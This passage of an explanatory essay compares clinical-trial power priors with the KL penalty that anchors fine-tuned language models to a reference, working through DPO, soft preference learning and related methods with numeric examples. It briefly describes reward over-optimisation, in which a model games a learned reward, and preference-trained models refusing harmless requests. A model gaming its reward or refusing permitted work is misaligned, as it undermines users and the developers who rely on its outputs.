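# How strongly a fine-tuned model should be anchored to its pretrained reference

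## Power priors and anchored fine-tuning: the background

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. They usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the training score that grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. Developers must choose the anchoring strength, usually written β, which sets the size of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and reduces the influence of the preference data.

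Statisticians who run clinical trials face a similar choice. A new trial may enrol only a few dozen patients on the standard treatment, while an older trial of the same treatment has data on hundreds. Adding the old patients makes the estimate more precise if they resemble the new ones, and biases it if they don't. Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed the power prior as a general method in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. It lets the analyst give the old patients less weight than the new ones. This weight is also a single number, an exponent a0 between 0 and 1.

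No published work appears to bring the two problems together. Any lesson applied from one field to the other is therefore an inference, even where the results in each field are solid.

### Old patients in a new trial

A typical drug trial splits patients at random between the new drug and a control treatment, then compares the groups. Earlier trials have often given the same control treatment to people with the same disease, so researchers may want to reuse those patients' records. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* lists the possible gains: more statistical power (the chance of detecting a real drug effect), more precise estimates and, where old controls replace new ones, a smaller and shorter trial. Reusing records is most appealing where patients are few, as in rare diseases and children's medicine.

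Old data can also change how we interpret a new result. Ibrahim and Chen describe a study in which 4 of 50 exposed animals and none of the 50 control animals develop a certain tumour. On its own, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). But if the tumour has hardly ever appeared in control animals of the same strain across many past studies, four cases are much more alarming, and the difference can become statistically significant when the analysis includes the earlier animals.

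Regulators accept this kind of borrowing in some cases. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of REBYOTA, a product made from gut bacteria that prevents repeat *Clostridioides difficile* infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally incorporated data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

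Old patients can be a poor comparison for new ones because nobody randomised the two groups together. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* points out that the standard of care may have improved between the two trials, or a different sort of patient may have started to enrol. A simulation study, *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, added a time trend to a set of eight historical control trials. Bias and false positives both increased under every rule the study tried for choosing which old trials to include, even the rule of including them all.

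### The power prior

The power prior comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a trial is run to estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as the share of patients who respond to the control treatment. The prior is a probability distribution over θ that represents what the analyst knew before the trial. The likelihood, L(θ; data), measures how probable the observed data would be for each possible value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, which represents what the analyst knows after the trial.

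To include an old trial at full strength, the analyst simply multiplies in its likelihood as well. Ibrahim and Chen's method raises that old likelihood to the power a0 first:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ; new data) × L(θ; old data)^a0 × p0(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the rescaling left out. The last factor, p0(θ), is the initial prior. It represents what the analyst believed before either trial and is usually vague. The power prior is the product of the last two factors.

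At a0 = 0, the old likelihood equals 1 for every θ and drops out of the formula. At a0 = 1, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the posterior from the old trial serving as the prior for the new one. Between these values, the old likelihood peaks in the same place but is flatter, so new data can shift the posterior more easily. The exponent can mathematically exceed 1, but Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, in *The Power Prior* (2015), consider it unnatural in settings such as clinical trials to give old patients more weight than new ones. They also urge analysts to repeat the analysis at several exponents, including 0 and 1.

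Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 control patients (30%) responded in the old trial and 20 of 40 (50%) in the new one. The old likelihood is θ^30 × (1 − θ)^70. Raising it to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0, so with a0 = 0.1, the old trial counts as 3 responders and 7 non-responders instead of 30 and 70.

The initial prior is Beta(1, 1), under which every response rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Beta distributions are convenient because updating them only requires adding the number of responders to the first parameter and the number of non-responders to the second. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. The posterior here is Beta(21 + 30·a0, 21 + 70·a0), with mean (21 + 30·a0) / (42 + 100·a0).

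| Exponent a0 | Old patients count as | Posterior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 patients | Beta(21, 21) | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 10 patients | Beta(24, 28) | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 50 patients | Beta(36, 56) | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 patients | Beta(51, 91) | 0.36 | 0.04 |

As a0 rises, the estimate moves from the new rate towards the old one and the uncertainty roughly halves. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the two groups of patients really have the same response rate, which the table can't show. If today's true rate is 50%, the estimate in the bottom row is wrong and its uncertainty is too small, since 0.50 lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. In that case, if the new trial tested a drug with no effect, about half the treated patients would respond, and the drug would appear to add 14 percentage points to the control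 estimate of 36%.

When the groups do match, the gain can be large. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, a simulation of survival trials, reports a scenario in which raising the exponent from 0 to 1 increased power from 79.4% to 92.9%. Much of the increase came between 0 and 0.3, and higher exponents added little.

### Effective sample size

The second column of the table shows how much the old trial contributes to the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of new observations the prior is worth. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* gives the general definition, which compares two analyses of the new data. One uses the informative prior, and the other uses a vague prior and adds m imaginary patients to the data. The effective sample size is the m that brings the two posteriors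 closest together.

Beta distributions need no search, because the effective sample size of Beta(a, b) is a + b. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses the same convention. The power prior in the example is Beta(1 + 30·a0, 1 + 70·a0), which has an effective sample size of 2 + 100·a0 patients. Two of those come from the flat initial prior and the rest from the old trial. More generally, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, give the effective sample size of a power prior with a fixed exponent as about a0 times the number of historical patients.

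How much an analysis borrows depends on the size of the old trial as well as the exponent. With 40 new patients, an exponent of 0.1 adds the equivalent of 10 patients if the old trial had 100, so the new trial carries more weight. If the old trial had 10,000, the same exponent adds 1,000, and the new trial has little influence. In the example, the two trials have equal weight at a0 = 0.4, where the old trial counts as 40 patients and the posterior mean is 0.40.

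The weight given to historical data can change a study's conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a 183-patient trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the historical data. They treated the exponent as uncertain and varied its prior while keeping the new data the same. A negative treatment coefficient favours the drug. With an average weight of 0.02 on the old trial (roughly 16 patients' worth), the estimated coefficient was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57, so the result was inconclusive. With an average weight of 0.53 (roughly 436 patients' worth), the coefficient was −0.36 and the interval, from −0.72 to −0.01, narrowly excluded zero.

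### From pretraining to preference data

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to any response y to a prompt x. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward.

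A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. For example, it might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on prompts paired with good responses. The resulting model usually becomes the reference.

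Writing good example responses is laborious, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose. Each choice yields a preference pair: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). The amount of preference data varies widely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million pairs, both far less data than a pretraining corpus contains.

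To turn choices into scores, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards have no natural zero.

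Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for each prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs.

### The penalty and its optimum

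Training the language model to score as high as it can on the reward model goes wrong because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on text unlike the responses that raters compared. Hard optimisation tends to find such text. Lambert lists repeated phrases, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The learned score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls, and this is generally called reward over-optimisation.

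The penalty for leaving the reference is meant to limit this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt,

KL(π, π_ref) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, since the average runs over the new model's own responses. The penalty is heavy when the new model often produces text that the reference would almost never produce, and much lighter when the new model merely drops something the reference used to say.

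Training then aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. β works as an exchange rate between reward and divergence. At β = 0.1, a change that costs 5 extra nats has to earn more than half a point of average reward to be worth making. Lambert calls a KL penalty of this sort the most popular way of restraining the optimisation as of 2026. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

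The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the results add up to 1.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Substituting the formula for π* shows that this expression equals log(π/π*) − log Z(x). The average of the first term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so π* is the unique optimum.

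Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With these scores fixed, β determines how far the optimal policy moves from the reference. With β = 10, B's probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. With β = 1, it rises to 0.40, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 0.999, and the divergence is 1.61 nats. At any β above zero, a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

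### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can't easily use the formula for π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to a prompt. They usually use reinforcement learning instead, which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model step by step. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler method for preference pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

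They solved the same formula for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry only uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a probability of the rater's choice written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and asking it to make the observed choices probable gives the DPO loss:

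Loss = −E[ log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

Here E is the average over the preference pairs, and σ is the same function as before. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since training began from the reference. The loss falls as the logarithm for the preferred response increases relative to the one for the rejected response.

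The loss anchors the model through the ratios of its probabilities to the reference's, without an explicit KL term. At the start of training the model and the reference are normally identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2, whichever response the reference favoured. Fitting a pair with 90% confidence requires β times the difference between the two logarithms to reach about 2.2. That takes a relative shift of 4.4 nats between the two responses at β = 0.5, and 22 nats at β = 0.1. Fitting the same preference data with a smaller β therefore moves the model further from its reference.

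The formulas that contain β and a0 do not determine their values. The trial statistician and the developer both have to decide how much earlier evidence should count when the newer evidence is scarce and may disagree with it. The statistician has 100 old patients and 40 new ones, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups. The developer has a model shaped by an enormous body of text and a much smaller set of human choices, and the two may favour different answers. This practical question comes before the algebra that the two formulas also share.

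## What carries over from trials to fine-tuning, and what does not

The formulas for the power prior and for KL-penalised fine-tuning look similar. Each multiplies a term for the older evidence by a term for the newer, and each has an adjustable number in an exponent. But a0 is the exponent on the old likelihood in the power prior, while β divides the reward in the fine-tuned optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β), and leaves the reference with an exponent of 1. To tell whether β discounts the reference as a0 discounts an old trial, we have to separate the penalty into its terms.

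### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL divergence is a difference between two averages, both over responses from the model in training:

KL(π, π_ref) = average of [−log π_ref(y|x)] − average of [−log π(y|x)]

The first average is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model often produces text that is improbable under the reference. The second is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Subtracting β · KL therefore lowers the objective by β for each nat of cross-entropy and raises it by β for each nat of entropy.

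Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two averages separate weights. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

This is the average, over the model's own responses, of r + β · log π_ref − α · log π. Dividing by −α turns it into a KL divergence plus a constant, as in the proof for the ordinary penalty, and the optimum is

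π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

At α = 1 this becomes π_ref^β · exp(r), which has the form of a power prior's posterior. The reference replaces the old likelihood, β replaces a0, exp(r) replaces the new likelihood, and the initial prior is flat. The scale of exp(r) is also right, because under Bradley–Terry the ratio of exp(r) for two responses equals the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Slocum and colleagues derived their formula to control the variety of a model's output, and the match with the power prior is an inference from that formula.

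The ordinary penalty sets α = β, and its optimum can be rewritten as

π_ref · exp(r/β) = [π_ref^β · exp(r)]^(1/β)

before rescaling. The expression in square brackets is the power-prior form with exponent β. The ordinary penalty then raises the whole of it to the power 1/β. So lowering β does discount the reference relative to the reward, but it also sharpens the entire distribution. At β = 0.1, the sharpening is a tenth power.

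The trial example from the previous section shows why a statistician would find this odd. In that example, 30 of 100 old patients and 20 of 40 new ones responded, and an exponent of 0.1 gave a posterior mean of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The counterpart of ordinary fine-tuning at β = 0.1 keeps all the old patients and counts every new patient ten times, as if 200 of 400 had responded. The posterior is then Beta(231, 271). Its mean is still 0.46 because the old and new evidence have the same relative weight as before, but its standard deviation is only 0.02 because both now count ten times as much.

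### What the sharpening does to a choice

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the effect with a divided population. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B, and the reference gives both the same probability. At the ordinary optimum, the odds on A are (0.8/0.2)^(1/β). When β = 0.1, that is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100. With α = 1, the model would give A 80% of the time at any β, a result they call proportional representation.

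The reference usually favours one answer. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, with the reference giving the one that raters prefer a probability of only 0.1. The reference margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, which here is log 0.1 − log 0.9 = −2.2. The preferred response has a reward one point higher, so about 73% of raters would choose it.

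| β | Probability of the preferred answer, ordinary penalty (α = β) | Probability of the preferred answer, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.69 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

At β = 0.1 and α = 1, the probability is close to the raters' 73%, shifted slightly towards the reference. Under the ordinary penalty, the same β almost eliminates the answer that the reference gave nine times in ten.

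In both columns, the probability of the preferred answer crosses one half at β = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.455. With α = 1, the log-odds on the preferred answer are 1 − 2.2β. Under the ordinary penalty they are (1 − 2.2β)/β, which has the same sign because β is positive. So β determines which answer is more probable, and α changes only the margin. This holds for any number of responses, since raising every probability to the same power leaves their order unchanged. A developer who wants only the most probable response can therefore ignore α.

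But most developers sample, so the sharpening matters to them. In their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences with β fixed at 0.1 and α at up to 11 times that. They then generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of quality and three of diversity. Developers usually get more variety from a DPO model by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than this on all nine pairings of the measures. It beat DPO combined with more careful sampling rules on six of the nine.

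A second experiment, again with β = 0.1, used math problems. A problem counts as solved if any of N sampled answers is right, so trying different approaches helps. The table shows results after 128 attempts per problem on the hardest problems in two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school math) and the more difficult MATH.

| Training and sampling | GSM8K, hard problems | MATH, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
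| DPO | 48.75% | 27.99% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 54.07% | 30.62% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.11 | 58.34% | 29.16% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.12 | 43.07% | 31.91% |

The gains are real but easily lost. Raising α from 0.11 to 0.12 lowered the GSM8K score by 15 percentage points. Plain DPO was best on medium-difficulty problems at every number of attempts, and mostly best on easy ones. With min-p sampling, which drops very improbable tokens, DPO beat soft preference learning on the hard GSM8K problems but lost to it on the hard MATH problems.

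None of these mathematics runs came close to α = 1. Slocum and colleagues report that values of α between β and 1 work best in practice, and suggest noisy ratings as one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the chat data, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, a policy that matches the split among raters reproduces that error, while a sharper policy acts more like a majority vote. The α = 1 formula is the cleanest translation of a power prior into fine-tuning, but the experiments give no reason to make it the default.

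They also tested calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions matches how often it is right. DPO made calibration worse than it was before preference training. Raising α above β soon made it better than before that training, at similar accuracy. One would expect this from the trial example, where counting the evidence ten times leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the stated uncertainty too small.

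### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The ordinary penalty also has a Bayesian reading, which doesn't need α. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Their posterior is the optimum π*. By the earlier proof, every improvement in the training objective brings the model closer to that posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When they can't compute a posterior exactly, they search a set of manageable distributions for the closest one.

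On this reading, the penalty is needed even if the reward model is perfect, because without it the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should remain a distribution over many responses, and that the penalty changes reward maximisation into a problem whose solution is such a distribution. On their view, a developer can fail either by defining the wrong posterior or by defining the right one and not reaching it.

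Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for the sequences of states that an AI agent passes through, and describes the result as already known from earlier work on control as inference. But Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers "limited guidance" on settings such as β. This is because β scales the evidence, and Bayes' theorem takes the evidence as given. In a trial, the number of patients sets the scale, so 40 new patients count as 40. In fine-tuning, a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether to count the raters' verdict once or ten times.

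The power prior keeps the new evidence at full weight and shrinks the old, while the ordinary penalty keeps the old evidence at full weight and scales the new up or down. The two are interchangeable if only the balance between old and new matters, but not if the spread of the result matters too.

### The same path between two distributions

A power prior is a compromise between ignoring the old trial and pooling it completely, and Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*, proved that it is the best compromise in a specific sense. Let q_none be the posterior at a0 = 0 and q_full the posterior at a0 = 1. As Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, restate the theorem, the posterior at any a0 between them is the distribution g that minimises

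(1 − a0) · KL(g, q_none) + a0 · KL(g, q_full)

Collecting the logarithms shows that this sum equals the KL divergence of g from a distribution proportional to q_none^(1 − a0) · q_full^a0, plus a constant. The sum is therefore smallest when g is that distribution, a weighted geometric mean of the two extremes. Both extremes contain the new likelihood and the initial prior, so each of these has exponent (1 − a0) + a0 = 1. The old likelihood appears only in q_full, so its exponent is a0.

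In the example, q_none is Beta(21, 21) and q_full is Beta(51, 91). Taking the geometric mean of two Beta distributions averages their parameters, which gives Beta(36, 56), the posterior at a0 = 0.5.

Fine-tuned models lie on paths of the same kind. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start with a model π_β that is optimal at strength β and ask what the optimum would be at strength β/λ. The answer needs no reward model:

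π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

This model equals the reference at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. Values of λ between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger anchor than the one used in training, and values above 1 correspond to a weaker one. By the same proof as for the power prior, each intermediate model minimises (1 − λ) · KL(π, π_ref) + λ · KL(π, π_β).

The two-response prompt can be used to check the formula. The preferred answer has a probability of 0.9996 under the tuned model at β = 0.1 and 0.1 under the reference. The optimum at β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.2, so the formula gives weights of 0.1^0.8 × 0.9996^0.2 = 0.158 to the preferred answer and 0.9^0.8 × 0.0004^0.2 = 0.192 to the other. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.45, which matches the table.

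However, the paths have different ends. A trial statistician starts with the new data alone and moves towards combining it with the old data. A developer starts with the reference alone and moves towards a model that combines it with the preference data, and no point on that path reflects the raters' preferences alone. Soft preference learning at α = 1 does have such a point, at β = 0, where its optimum is proportional to exp(r). In the two-response example, this gives the raters' 73%.

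Geometric averaging is only one way to combine two distributions. It favours values to which both give reasonable probability. If the response rate was 30% in the old trial and 50% in the new one, the halfway posterior centres on 39%, even if no group of patients ever responded at that rate. Kimura and Bondell replace the KL divergence with a broader family of divergences and show that some of them produce a posterior with two peaks, one near each trial's result. The equivalent for language models would be to answer some prompts as the reference does and others as the tuned model does, rather than favouring responses that are likely under both.

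The identity for language models is exact for whole responses at the true optimum. Liu and colleagues apply it token by token as an approximation, and in their comparisons the results mostly match those of models retrained at other strengths.

### The version in parameter space

The comparison so far has been between a distribution over a response rate and a distribution over texts. A method more similar to the power prior works on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

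With plenty of historical data, a power prior is approximately a normal distribution centred on the old estimate. Ibrahim and Chen give the result for generalised linear models, a broad class that includes logistic regression: the covariance is the old estimate's covariance divided by a0. Taking logarithms turns this into a quadratic penalty,

−log prior(θ) ≈ (a0/2) · H · (θ − θ_old)² + constant

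where H, the information in the old data, measures how sharply the old likelihood falls away from its peak. For the old trial, θ_old is 0.3 and H is 100/(0.3 × 0.7) = 476. Moving the estimate to 0.5 costs 9.5 nats at a0 = 1 and 0.95 at a0 = 0.1. The exact costs are 8.2 and 0.82, so the approximation is rough this far from the peak, though it scales with a0 in the same way.

Machine learning arrived at this penalty from another direction. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on a second tends to lose the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which treats what the network learned from the first task as a normal distribution over its parameters and uses it as the prior for the second. In the notation of *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), with the weight renamed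 w, training minimises

loss_new(θ) + (w/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

The sum runs over all the parameters. F_i is the Fisher information for parameter i, which measures how much the old task depends on it, so parameters that mattered to the old task are harder to move than the others. If loss_new is an average over n new examples and F_i is an average over N old ones, a power prior with exponent a0 corresponds to w = a0 · N/n, the prior's effective sample size divided by the size of the new sample. For the trial at a0 = 0.1, w would be 10/40, or 0.25.

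Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, come closest to using a power prior on a pretrained network. They fitted a normal distribution to the parameters of a pretrained image-recognition network, multiplied its covariance by a factor of at least 1, and used the result as the prior for a new classification task. Multiplying a normal distribution's covariance by 10 is the same as raising its density to the power 0.1. They widened the distribution for the same reason statisticians use a power prior. More pretraining data keeps narrowing the distribution around the best parameters for the old task, but those may not be the best parameters for the new one.

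They chose the factor by trying a range of values on held-out data from the new task. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, and a prior that was too narrow did much more harm than one that was too wide. A prior that included how parameters vary together also did better than one that treated them as independent, as elastic weight consolidation does. These results come from image classifiers trained on labelled pictures, where the new labels are reliable. They support discounting a pretrained prior in general, but they can't show whether too weak an anchor is also the safer mistake when the new evidence is a learned reward.

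For small changes, the ordinary KL penalty also acts as a penalty on parameter changes. KL(π, π_ref) is approximately half the squared change in the parameters, weighted by the Fisher information of the model's responses, so β takes the place of w. However, this Fisher information is computed on the fine-tuning prompts, so it is low for any parameter that has little effect on the responses to those prompts, however much pretraining data went into setting it. The KL penalty would let such a parameter drift, whereas elastic weight consolidation would protect it if the old task depended on it.

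### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference is why each distribution is wide. A trial posterior is wide because the analyst doesn't know the one true response rate, and with enough patients it should narrow to that rate. A language model's distribution is wide largely because a prompt has many acceptable responses. Narrowing it to one is often a fault, as Korbak and colleagues stress.

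Collecting more data reduces the old trial's influence on the estimate, but it does not loosen the anchor in fine-tuning when β is fixed. Suppose the new trial enrolled 400 patients instead of 40, again with half of them responding. Even with the old trial at full weight, the estimate would rise from 0.36 to 0.46, because the new patients would outweigh the old ones. In fine-tuning, a reward model that fits the ratings exactly gives an answer the same lead, log 4 = 1.39 points, whether 8 of 10 raters prefer it or 8,000 of 10,000 do. At a fixed β, the optimal policy is the same too. Extra raters make the reward more accurate, but a developer who wants more data to have more influence on the policy has to lower β.

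The reference also comes without a sample size. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, shows how much a statistician can do with one. If the aim is to predict the new data as well as possible, the best exponent is approximately

a0 = d / (2 · N · D + d)

where d is the number of parameters, N the number of old patients, and D the KL divergence per patient between the old and new populations. If the true response rates were 30% and 50%, D would be 0.082 nats. The best exponent for 100 old patients would then be 0.057, so the old trial would be worth about 6 patients. For 10,000 old patients the exponent falls to 0.0006, and the old trial is still worth about 6.

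A developer has no obvious substitute for N. The pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens, but they aren't independent observations of which answer people prefer. A count can't be recovered from the reference's probabilities either. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) both have a mean of 0.3, but the second represents a hundred times as many patients. A reference probability of 0.3 is like the mean without the count, and it may rest on a handful of documents or on millions. The "effective sample size" of a reference model is therefore at best a metaphor until someone defines an experiment that would measure it.

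A related problem is that β has no natural upper limit. The limit on a0 has a clear meaning, because at a0 = 1 an old patient counts as much as a new one. β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence from the reference. Multiplying both the reward and β by 10 leaves the optimum unchanged, so β = 1 has no clear meaning until the reward's scale is fixed. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two further roles for β, neither of which limits it to 1. It is the multiplier that enforces a limit on divergence from the reference, and in DPO it sets the steepness of the curve that turns differences in log-probability into predicted choices.

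Large values of β also affect the two formulas differently. As β grows, the ordinary optimum returns to the reference and all its variety. The α = 1 form goes past the reference and eventually puts all its probability on the reference's most likely response. At β = 2, it gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.03, well below the reference's 0.1. A developer who uses the power-prior form should also keep its upper limit on β.

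Trials and fine-tuning also differ in which evidence is suspect. In a trial, the new patients are the standard, and a0 limits how far data from the less trusted old patients can distort the result. In fine-tuning, the new evidence reaches the model through a learned reward, which is itself suspect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the raters behind it often disagree, and cite studies in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% to 72% of the time. Training also steers the model towards responses that score well, including those with undeserved scores, which is how reward over-optimisation arises. Estimating a response rate doesn't select patients in this way. So an argument for a small a0, which protects the new data from the old, doesn't automatically justify a small β, because the anchor may be there to protect the model from the new data.

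These formulas all describe an optimum that training may never reach. In the trial example, a statistician can compute the posterior exactly, so the reported exponent is the one actually applied. But a developer trains for a limited number of steps, on a network that, as Korbak and colleagues note, may be unable to represent the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. It also says the formal equivalence with Bayesian inference may not hold for training that relies on early stopping.

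A half-trained model might still resemble the optimum for some larger β. Korbak and colleagues note that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, though their theory doesn't explain why. Exact optima at successively lower β would trace the same curve if rewards under the reference were normally distributed with variance s², because the gain in reward would be s²/β and the divergence s²/(2β²). This match suggests the resemblance but doesn't establish it, since two models can have the same reward and divergence and still give different answers. Two runs with the same β but different numbers of steps can also end at quite different distances from the reference, so developers need to report the divergence they reached along with the β they set.

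## Choosing the reference and a fixed strength

A developer chooses the reference model first, then the penalty's units, and then β, because a value of β means little without the other two. Trial statistics now has an exact formula for how strong the anchoring should be, but it applies only to a narrow kind of fine-tuning problem.

### Which model to anchor to

The usual reference is the supervised fine-tuned model from which preference training starts, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Using the pretrained model instead would push the model to undo its supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a pretrained model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 1% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions, and supervised fine-tuning raises this to 90%. If the pretrained model is the reference, each "Paris" adds log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 nats to the divergence,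 which lowers the reward by 0.45 points at β = 0.1. If the fine-tuned model is the reference, the same answer incurs no penalty at the start of preference training.

A later checkpoint also keeps behavior it learned in earlier training. Lambert observes that it can be hard to stop a model from refusing harmless requests once it has been through preference training, and that the pretrained model is often a better place to start. Using a preference-trained model as the reference would make the refusals even harder to remove, because the penalty is heaviest on answers that the reference rarely gives.

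OpenAI found a way to keep a model near its pretraining data without using the pretrained model as the reference. When InstructGPT scored worse on standard language benchmarks, its developers added to the objective γ times the average log-probability that the model gives to documents from the pretraining corpus. Judging by the two formulas, this term resembles a power prior more closely than the KL penalty does, because a power prior also adds a multiple of the old data's log-likelihood.

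The reference can also be a stronger model than the one in training. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* with two supervised fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own answers, with a correction for length. The table gives the best win rate for each reference and the β that produced it.

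| Model in training | Before DPO | Its own starting model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57% | 16.25% (β = 0.01) | 20.25% (β = 1) | 15.37% (β = 0.01) |
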